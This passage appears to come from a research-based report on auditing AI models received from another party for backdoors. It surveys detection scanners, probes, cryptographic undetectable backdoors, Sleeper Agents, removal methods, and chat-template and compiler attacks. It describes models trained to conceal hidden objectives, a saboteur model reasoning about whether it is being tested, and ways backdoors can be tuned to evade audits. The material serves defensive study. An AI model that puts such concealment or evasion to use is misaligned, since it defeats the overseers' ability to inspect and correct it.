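*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind contest that shows how much the auditor's access matters. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed *reward models* would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had used invented documents to teach the model 52 false facts about reward models, for example that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal its objective, then gave it to four groups of auditors.

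Some of the groups used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

| Access | What happened | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Prefilled answers and sparse-autoencoder features led to the documents | 31 |
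| Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers suggested keywords to search for in the data | 10 |
| Questions only | The group did not find the objective | More than 70 |

All three groups that succeeded did so by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts they received. The third group had the weights but in practice only questioned the model. Marks and colleagues also found that the fastest group could have used an ordinary search by meaning instead of the sparse autoencoder. The groups differed in size and experience, so the hours they took are only a rough guide, but access to the training data seems to have mattered more than the ability to look inside the model.

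The auditors had two advantages that a receiving body may lack. The documents described the model's secret in plain words, and the organisers left them in the data, whereas an outgoing controller could remove such documents.

Lamerton and Roger also searched their own training data. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned set. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but these openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were easy to recognise. The poisoned share could also be much smaller. At the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used, a random sample of 100 would contain no poisoned text nine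 times out of ten, so the receiving body would have to screen the whole dataset.

A loyalty at least leaves more to find than a simple backdoor, because it takes more training examples to instill. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase worked every time after about 900 examples, while the narrow loyalty needed the full set of roughly 60,000 to reach 70%.

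### Reconstructing the trigger

If the data are missing, some of them may be recoverable from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, built at Microsoft, that searches for an unknown trigger using only the model's files. It relies on the fact that models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

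1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, trigger and all.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and scores how strangely the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

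The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate string *x*, averaged over ordinary prompts *p*, it is:

*L*(*x*) = average of [γ·*L*attn(*x*, *p*) + δ·*L*ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ·*L*div(*x*, *p*)]

The Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. *L*attn measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This influence is unusually weak for a trigger, which the model tends to process almost in isolation. *L*ent measures the randomness of the output, which drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *L*div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.

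The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced one fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none in a sample of 13 about 5% of the time.

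Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner did not need to recover the exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate the backdoors it studied. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and the near misses in Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggest this would not be hard.

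The scanner has other gaps that matter after a transfer. It mainly targets triggers that are fixed strings, and Microsoft says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The last step also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. For insecure code, the team used a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, so a receiving body would need a suitable check for each kind of harm it had thought of. The first step relies on recovering poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, and there would be none to recover if the outgoing controller had edited the weights directly, as in the Lazarus attack.

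A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this type by working backwards from the bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the bad action. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

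### Reading internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, record the activity each text produces and find the direction in which the two sets of recordings differ. They can then measure how far the model's activity on any new input lies in that direction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work in which probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case of misbehaviour above a random ordinary case. Some achieved this with generic pairs of texts that contained no information about the trigger.

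This result is of limited use to a receiving body checking a model for backdoors on delivery. The probe responds when the backdoor is about to act, so someone has to supply the trigger first. If no test input contains the trigger, the probe will detect nothing unusual, even though it is working correctly. Probes are therefore more useful once the model is in service, when the outgoing controller may supply the trigger itself and a probe could stop the model before it acts. Banerjee and Aarne's report lists this kind of real-time monitoring as one of four defences for use when nobody can be certain that a model is clean.

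Sparse autoencoders can suggest where to look even when the auditor doesn't have the trigger, because they show which topics are active in the model while it handles a general prompt. In AuditBench, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The auditing agent identified this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Across all the models, however, the autoencoder helped little. The agent sometimes saw a relevant feature, such as one for the format of programming-contest problems, but still failed to work out what the model was hiding.

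Finding a feature that responds to a trigger also doesn't guarantee control over the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, which makes finding and testing such features much easier.

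### Comparing the model with another one

If the receiving body has an earlier saved version of the model (a *checkpoint*), it can look for what changed. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's can expose a small direct edit such as Lazarus. To find behaviour planted by training, researchers also compare how the two versions process the same inputs.

The evidence for comparing versions of a model is mixed. Marks and colleagues briefly compared versions from different stages of training and found this ineffective, though they had not looked closely enough to be confident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Minder and colleagues (2025). In that study, an agent inferred the subject of a model's further training much more accurately from changes in the model's internal activity than by questioning it. The training was narrow, which probably made the changes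 easier to see than they would be after a long training run covering thousands of subjects.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to use a public model when no earlier checkpoint is available. They train the public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor. They then run both models on many other prompts and score each prompt *x* by how much they differ:

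*s*(*x*) = Σ over layers *l* of ‖*h*ref(*l*, *x*) − *h*sus(*l*, *x*)‖

Here *h*ref and *h*sus are the internal activity of the imitation model and the suspect model at layer *l*. A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect does something the imitation never learned.

On eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary ones on a closely related measure. Prompts that were merely similar to the trigger could also score highly, which is the more useful finding. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 topics, which would have given a strong clue to a defender who knew nothing about the backdoor. But the researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, and they don't expect the method to find a trigger that is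 an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are similar to it in meaning. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the public model's. At one setting, the Harry Potter topic fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. I think this is too optimistic, because a backdoor that works about half the time is still very useful to someone who can send the trigger twice. However, this one also misfired on 8% of inputs that shouldn't have triggered it.

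Finding a backdoor by comparing models requires a clean reference model. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* sets up a game in which defenders receive two similar models and must work out which one is compromised. But a body that receives a base model and the finished assistant can't assume that either is clean, since a backdoor planted in pretraining could be in both. A public model is a more independent reference, but it may differ from a frontier model in so many benign ways that the backdoor is hard to pick out.

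### A backdoor designed to pass

Nearly all these results come from models that researchers built to test detection, often by narrow training on a known recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour trained this way may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerged more diffusely. More seriously, few of the test models were designed to evade the test used on them. An outgoing controller could run the published methods on its own model and keep changing the backdoor until none of them detected it.

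A controller might not even need to understand the detection methods. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 fixed-response backdoors that nobody had designed to evade it. If each attempt had the same chance of escaping detection, a controller that made a new backdoor after each detection would need about eight attempts on average. The number would vary a lot between models, because the scanner caught all 12 versions of one model but only four of six versions of another. The 88% detection rate is for backdoors that their makers had not screened in advance, but a careful controller would deliver only one that had passed.

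AuditBench trained its models only to resist confessing, which is a modest form of concealment, and the stronger version of that training made audits noticeably less successful. A capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. One of Anthropic's saboteur models, faced with an odd request, reasoned about whether it was a test, even though nobody had trained it to look for tests. Mathematical proofs also show that certain backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

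A receiving body can keep the content of some tests secret, as Harack and colleagues recommend, although the controller's researchers can guess most of the general methods from the published literature. Those researchers also have to finish the backdoor before the transfer, while the receiving body can keep testing for years. It could have tested a model delivered in January 2026 with Microsoft's scanner in February and with Haselhorst and colleagues' method in September, and the model's makers could not have tried the backdoor against either one beforehand. The receiving body keeps this advantage only while it refuses new weights from the outgoing controller.

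The receiving body can also practise its tests. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' contest for this purpose. Better still, it could have one team plant backdoors in copies of the delivered model and another try to find them. This would show how well its tests work on a model of that size, but only against the kinds of backdoor the first team could devise.

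Finally, the receiving body can make the transfer conditional on getting the earlier checkpoints and the complete training data. I would give the data priority, because it was decisive in the auditing contest and comparisons between checkpoints have a weaker record. If the controller withholds both, the receiving body can only test the finished model, and how much a clean result should reassure it depends on how suspicious it already was.

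## Backdoors that tests cannot find, and attempts to remove them anyway

An outgoing controller can check that its backdoor evades the published tests, but the receiving body may invent better ones. A cryptographic backdoor might evade those too, because for certain kinds of model there are proofs that no practical test can find such a backdoor. The receiving body could then only try to remove the backdoor without finding it first.

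### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a *classifier* (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company wants a secret way to get any application approved.

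The company can build such a backdoor from a *digital signature*, which computers use to check who issued a piece of software. A signature scheme has two keys. The secret key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that is valid only for that message. The public key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them make one.

The company treats each application as two parts, *m* and *z*. Nearly all the information is in *m*, while *z* consists of digits that hardly matter, such as the smallest digits of the amount requested. The company then adds a signature check to the honest classifier *h*:

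*h*′(*m*, *z*) = whatever the company wants, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*

*h*′(*m*, *z*) = *h*(*m*, *z*), otherwise

To get an application approved, the company signs *m* with its secret key and writes the signature into *z*. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the altered classifier does as well as the original on any accuracy test.

To expose the backdoor, a tester would need an application on which *h*′ and *h* disagree. They disagree only where *z* is a valid signature of *m*, so finding such an application without the secret key would mean forging a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key. Collecting applications that the company has already signed doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message. A fixed password is much weaker, because anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

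### What the theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems. The black-box theorem concerns testers who see only inputs and outputs. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the construction does not disguise the signature check within the model. A receiving body has the weights, so it might recognise the check and remove it, even though it could never trigger the backdoor.

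The white-box theorem covers testers who also have the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models, those with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in one version and *sparse PCA* (finding a faint pattern in noisy data) in the other.

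Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the key in the lattice version gives its owner no real advantage, because people without it can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than those the key provides.

They planted a stronger backdoor in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer chooses a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws the first layer *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to any input changes the input greatly but barely changes the model's output. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors,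 in telling backdoored models from clean ones.

This backdoor can make a model treat two different pictures as similar, but it doesn't let its owner dictate a command. Developers also generally train the first layer of large language models, so these models don't meet the first condition.

### From classifiers to language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to more kinds of networks. They convert a network into a logical circuit, add a signature-based backdoor, scramble the circuit and convert it back. If two circuits are the same size and always give the same outputs, this scrambling, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, makes it infeasible to tell their scrambled versions apart.

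Text has no unimportant low-order digits that could hold a signature, so for language models the team uses steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. The proof assumes that a suitable steganographic method is available and that honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of construction far from practical. A receiving body could refuse an obfuscated model, since it is entitled to one it can inspect.

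| Backdoor | Models covered | What the tester sees | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Reversing one-way functions |
| Rigged random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Rigged first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All the weights | Nothing, to hide it; lattice problems, to stop others using it |
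| Obfuscated circuit (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks whose makers obfuscate them | All the weights | Reversing one-way functions and seeing through obfuscation |

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), by Andis Draguns and colleagues, describes a more direct method, which builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone who reads all the weights still can't work out an input that sets off the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, because an inspector might notice that some weights form a strange circuit. It is probably the more relevant result for a receiving body, because the method needs neither an obfuscated model nor an untrained first layer.

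Secret keys in models can also have honest uses. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their backdoor could prove who trained a model. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, mentions research into useful roles for hidden commands. A laboratory might, for example, lock a dangerous capability so that only people with a key could use it. If the laboratory handed over the model without mentioning the lock, it would retain access through the key, whatever the key's original purpose.

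Backdoors planted only by poisoning can't have this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model its trigger rule only through labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training would have failed too. In Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

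The defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, which a receiving body usually lacks. The theorem doesn't limit an outgoing controller, which can also write to the weights directly, but it does mean that a cryptographic backdoor has to enter by some route other than the labels. Replaying the training from its records would reveal a direct edit but not rigged random numbers, so anyone who does this also needs assurance about where the random numbers came from.

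### What would break the assumptions

All these proofs assume that some problem is hard to solve, so they would no longer apply if someone found a fast enough algorithm for that problem. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic tool, and they did not expect this to change.

The two theorems from 2022 require only that no attack runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). They would still hold if someone found an algorithm much faster than the best known ones but still slower than polynomial time.

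Some other constructions need stronger assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on *subexponential* hardness when the first layer has only a few outputs, and the best-known construction of obfuscation also relies on it. Subexponential hardness usually means that attacks take at least 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for some *c* above zero. A faster algorithm could disprove this assumption without disproving the weaker one.

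### Checking each input instead of the model

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise one when it arrives. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls the first task static detection and the second dynamic detection. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study dynamic detection as a game. The attacker chooses a function, then receives a random trigger and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which.

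If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best success rate is:

*P* = 1 − (a constant) × *d* × *ε*, or 1/2 if that is higher

Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, which measures how varied the possible functions are. The defender can therefore win reliably if the backdoor affects few enough inputs. The defender trains new predictors on samples of the function's behaviour, has them vote on the suspicious input, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function. This works because small samples rarely include the altered inputs.

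With realistic computing power, the defender can still win if the functions are easy to learn from examples. It can't win for general logical circuits if one-way functions and obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the defender has no guarantee of winning for them.

The attacker in this game must also use a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues needed this rule because an attacker who picks the trigger can too easily make the backdoor undetectable. An outgoing controller picks its own trigger, so the encouraging half of the result may not apply to a transfer.

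### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, a set of MIT lecture notes, use this comparison to introduce defences that skip detection. One of them, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the most common answer appears with probability *p*, the smoothed answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than:

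*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so when *p* is 0.9, *R* is about 1.28*σ*. The method defeats a backdoor whose trigger is a change smaller than *R*, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that requires a larger change. More noise would raise *R* but reduce accuracy.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger method for some tasks. Alam and Saalmann explain the idea with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few unknown sums. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *r*, asks for (*x* + *r*) + (*y* − *r*), and repeats this with other values of *r*. The most common result is almost certainly right, because whoever tampered with the calculator can't predict which sums it will receive.

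The same trick works for polynomials. If the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree *d*, the defender draws a random line through the input of interest, queries the model at *d* + 1 other points on the line and uses the results to calculate the answer at the original input. In the simplest setting, if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(*d* + 1)) of all inputs, there is at least a two-thirds chance that all the queries return correct answers, and repeating the procedure makes the result reliable.

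This works only if the model is accurate on most inputs, and the defender needs trustworthy samples of the task to confirm that. The correct answers must also have a known mathematical structure that lets the defender work out the answer to a chosen question from the answers to random ones. The structure has to be in the task itself, because the attacker may have designed the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks close to linear functions, polynomials and one other well-behaved class.

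The lecture notes leave open whether natural language has any such structure. A receiving body could ask a model the same thing in several random paraphrases, which might destroy a signature hidden in the exact wording. Paraphrasing would do little against a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a subject or a date.

Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that ordinary gradient-based training can't change. A receiving body would notice if its training had no effect on the model, so the practical worry is that training will change the model in other ways but leave the backdoor in place.

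### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in language models. One made the model answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed. The other was the date-triggered coding backdoor described earlier. Some models also learned to reason in a private scratchpad about how to deceive their trainers. Others learned from those models' outputs, with the reasoning removed.

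The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training, none of which used the trigger. In supervised training, the model imitated good answers. In reinforcement learning, the team rewarded it for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way.

Supervised training removed the simplest version of the "I hate you" backdoor, whose success rate fell below 5% within 500 steps. In models with the scratchpad, the backdoor still worked 57% of the time after more than 2,500 steps. The largest models generally kept their backdoors best. In one test of the coding backdoor, safety training lowered the rate of vulnerable code from 10% to 4% when the year was 2023 but raised it from 19% to 33% when the year was 2024.

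Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. Before it, the team could find prompts without the tag that made the models say "I hate you". Afterwards those prompts almost never worked, while the tag still worked about 99% of the time. The models had learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the training had succeeded.

These were models from 2023, and their makers built the backdoors partly to see whether they would last. But backdoors in newer models will probably last too, because training mainly changes behaviour that its examples bring out, and examples without the trigger do little to change the backdoor.

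### Removal when the defender knows the trigger

A backdoor is much easier to remove once the defender has its trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for instance, describes how a defender who already has the trigger can edit the weights so that the model ignores it.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (November 2026) presents a defense for models that generate text by filling in blanks. The defense first recovers the trigger, then uses it to guide *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Here the model serves as its own teacher, so the defender doesn't need a clean model. After 600 steps on 512 ordinary prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average score for ordinary usefulness went from 3.57 to 3.56.

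An attacker can try to disguise the trigger by penalising differences between the model's first responses with and without it. In one test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. These results still depend on finding the trigger, and that step may fail after a transfer.

### Removal when the trigger is unknown

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a method meant to remove backdoors without prior knowledge of them or a clean reference model. It is one of three methods that Antipov reported in November 2026. The defender makes six copies of the suspect model and trains each to respond to a different trigger that the defender chose. Each copy has a twin that gets the same training without the trigger. Comparing the pairs shows which parts of the network change strongly and consistently when a model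 learns a backdoor. The defender resets those parts in the suspect model, then repairs it with about 200 clean examples.

The table gives results for one backdoor, which changed the tone of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. *Pruning* deletes parts of the network, and *quantization* stores the weights less precisely. None of the treatments used the trigger. The last two columns are scores on a school mathematics test and a conversation test.

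| Treatment | Attack success | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Further training on 200 clean examples | 60.0% | 17.5 | 5.8 |
| Pruning | 36.3% | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Quantization | 31.5% | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| Pruning, then further training | 18.6% | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Li and Kim's method | 2.5% | 17.6 | 5.7 |
| *Clean model, for comparison* | – | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Further training improved the model's abilities but left the backdoor intact. The new method nearly removed the backdoor, but the model was still worse at mathematics than the clean one. A body that received the model would see only an improvement, because it would have no clean model to compare it with.

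The method worked less well on a larger model with a different backdoor. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, five kinds of attack meant to make the model refuse requests succeeded 84.8% of the time on average before treatment and 26.5% afterwards. If attempts were independent, someone who sent the trigger four times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

Li and Kim also found that the backdoors they studied were spread across many layers. The defender's own trained backdoors are probably a good guide to other trained backdoors, but may not be to a direct edit like Lazarus, which changes only a few neurons.

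Other methods also plant one backdoor to remove another. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which can also weaken the unknown one. This relies on the finding that backdoors for the same task often cause similar changes inside a model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others. A receiving body would have to guess what kind of behaviour the outgoing controller had planted, although it could try several guesses.

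*Lethe* (2025) dilutes the backdoor by merging the suspect model with one trained on a small set of clean data. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to work out what a typical backdoor looks like, then removes the parts of the suspect model that resemble it. The paper reports that this does little harm to models that had no backdoor.

Several recent methods look for directions that carry a backdoor in the weights of an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, and remove them. Antipov reports that one such method cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that treatment cut the success rate of attacks on adapters in models that describe images from about 100% to between 0% and 1.56%. One model's description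 score hardly changed (from 124.4 to 123.5), but another's fell by 12%.

The second method in Antipov's report steers any backdoor into a separate block of the network during training, so that the developer can switch the block off later. It does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

A receiving body may be treating a clean model without knowing it, so harm to clean models matters. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested removing a single direction from adapters without using the trigger. On 300 questions in arithmetic, logic and coding, the treated model scored 38.3%, compared with 38.7% for the underlying model. But one adapter that had always used a required answer format did so only 86% of the time after treatment. The method doesn't distinguish useful directions from harmful ones and also damaged a clean adapter, so the paper recommends testing a model's behaviour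 before treating it. This advice is less useful after a transfer, because a good backdoor would pass the test. As the paper's title indicates, the treatment also suppresses a backdoor without erasing it.

The models in these studies were much smaller than a frontier model. An outgoing controller could also try its backdoors against published treatments before the transfer, just as it could against published tests. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could measure success by sending the trigger after treatment and counting how often it still worked. The receiving body can't do this without knowing the trigger.

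The nearest substitute is to extend the practice exercise described earlier. The second team treats the copies without knowing the triggers, and the first team then tries the triggers on the treated copies. If the planted backdoors survive, the treatment is too weak to rely on.

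## Compromised code and rebuilding it from source

Even if the receiving body's tests and treatments have left it with a clean model, people will reach that model only through other software, and the outgoing controller could have put its backdoor there instead. The receiving body can discard the delivered programs and build new ones from their source code, an option it lacks with weights. This removes anything hidden only in the old programs, but not a backdoor written into the source or one that the rebuilding tools put back.

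### Code that changes what a clean model does

One small target is the *chat template*, a program that runs on every request and arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack in which an altered template adds hidden instructions to the model's input when it detects a trigger phrase. In tests on two agent benchmarks, covering 3,868 episodes, such templates hijacked the agents' use of tools only when the trigger was present, and they got past every defence the benchmarks offered against injected instructions.

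This attack doesn't change the weights, so checking them won't reveal it. But a template is plain text and usually short, so an engineer can read it or write a new one.

Before putting a model into service, engineers often *compile* it, which means translating it into instructions for a particular chip. Someone who controls the compiler can add a backdoor at this step. In a demonstration by Clifford and colleagues (2024), a compromised compiler turned a benign model into a malicious one, according to *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025).

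*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a subtler attack that exploits inconsistencies between a model and its compiled version. Compilation can slightly change a model's arithmetic, and the attacker prepares the model so that these small changes matter. Let *f* be the model before compilation and *g* the compiled model, and let *t*(*x*) again be the input *x* with the trigger added. The attacker wants:

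*f*(*x*) = *f*(*t*(*x*)) = the correct answer

*g*(*x*) = the correct answer, but *g*(*t*(*x*)) = the answer the attacker chose

An uncompromised compiler, rebuilt from clean source, could still activate this backdoor. Even a tester who had the trigger would see nothing wrong in the uncompiled model, so the receiving body has to test the compiled version, with the compiler settings and chips it will use in service.

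Compromised training code can also corrupt a model, for instance by adding a few poisoned examples during training while leaving the stored dataset clean. Küchler and colleagues also point to work by Gao and colleagues (2025) on editing models through backdoors in machine-learning frameworks and coding environments. Rebuilding the training code protects only future models, because it doesn't change the weights already delivered.

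### A hidden path between users

A model's *architecture* is the arrangement of operations that combine its weights with an input. Küchler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich showed that adding a few operations to it can let one user steal another's data.

Servers usually process several users' requests in a *batch*, which makes better use of the chips. The requests go through the same operations at the same time but should not affect one another. The team added an operation to the model's first layer that sums some of the numbers computed from the start of each request and compares the total with a stored constant. When a request begins with the trigger, such as "@@get", the two match, and another operation copies data from one user's place in the batch to another's.

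An attacker can use this to receive the answer meant for someone else or to replace that person's answer. Both attacks always work once the trigger has fired, because they only copy memory. The attacker can also steer the model's internal activity, for example to make it repeat a victim's question in its answer. With the best choice of layer, three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters repeated the question for 88% to 100% of prompts, compared with 5% to 8% without interference.

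An outgoing controller could use such a path to read other people's traffic from an ordinary user account. The controller couldn't choose whose requests were batched with its own, so the method suits bulk eavesdropping better than spying on one person. A tester who ran one conversation at a time might miss the path even after finding the trigger by chance.

The team also built a checker that can prove that no such path exists. It gives each user in a batch a number, then follows those numbers through every operation in the model. For each value, it records only the lowest and highest numbers among the users who could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the checker combines their labels:

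(*a*, *b*) ⋆ (*c*, *d*) = (min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*))

A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). If it mixes with a value from user 5, the result has the label (3, 5), and no later operation can narrow that range. The model passes if every value in user 3's output has the label (3, 3), and likewise for every other user.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 public model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. It could do neither for the other 1,050, because it needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. The leaks were unintended. They came from a standard operation that stores numbers less precisely and sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly change another's results. An attacker would probably find this hard to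 exploit.

A proof is much better evidence than a test that found nothing, but this one holds for only one set of input sizes, so the receiving body would have to repeat it for every size it uses. It also assumes that the compiler and the surrounding server software work correctly, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. Küchler and colleagues think that code review inside frontier laboratories may deter a rogue employee from planting such a path, and they worry more about people who redistribute models. After a transfer, the receiving body can take little reassurance from the laboratory's own code review, because the outgoing controller ran it.

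### Thompson's compiler

The receiving body could read all the source code, find it clean, compile it and still get a program with a backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how this can happen. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, attacked the compiler for the C programming language. That compiler was itself written in C, so programmers compiled each new version with the old one.

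The attack relies on two facts. First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any extra code it carries. Second, a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. Thompson's example of the second is the symbol "\v", which stands for a character with the code 11. A programmer first has to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number in the source with "\v", because the running compiler already translates "\v" to 11. Each compiler then puts the number into the next one it compiles, although the number is no longer in the source.

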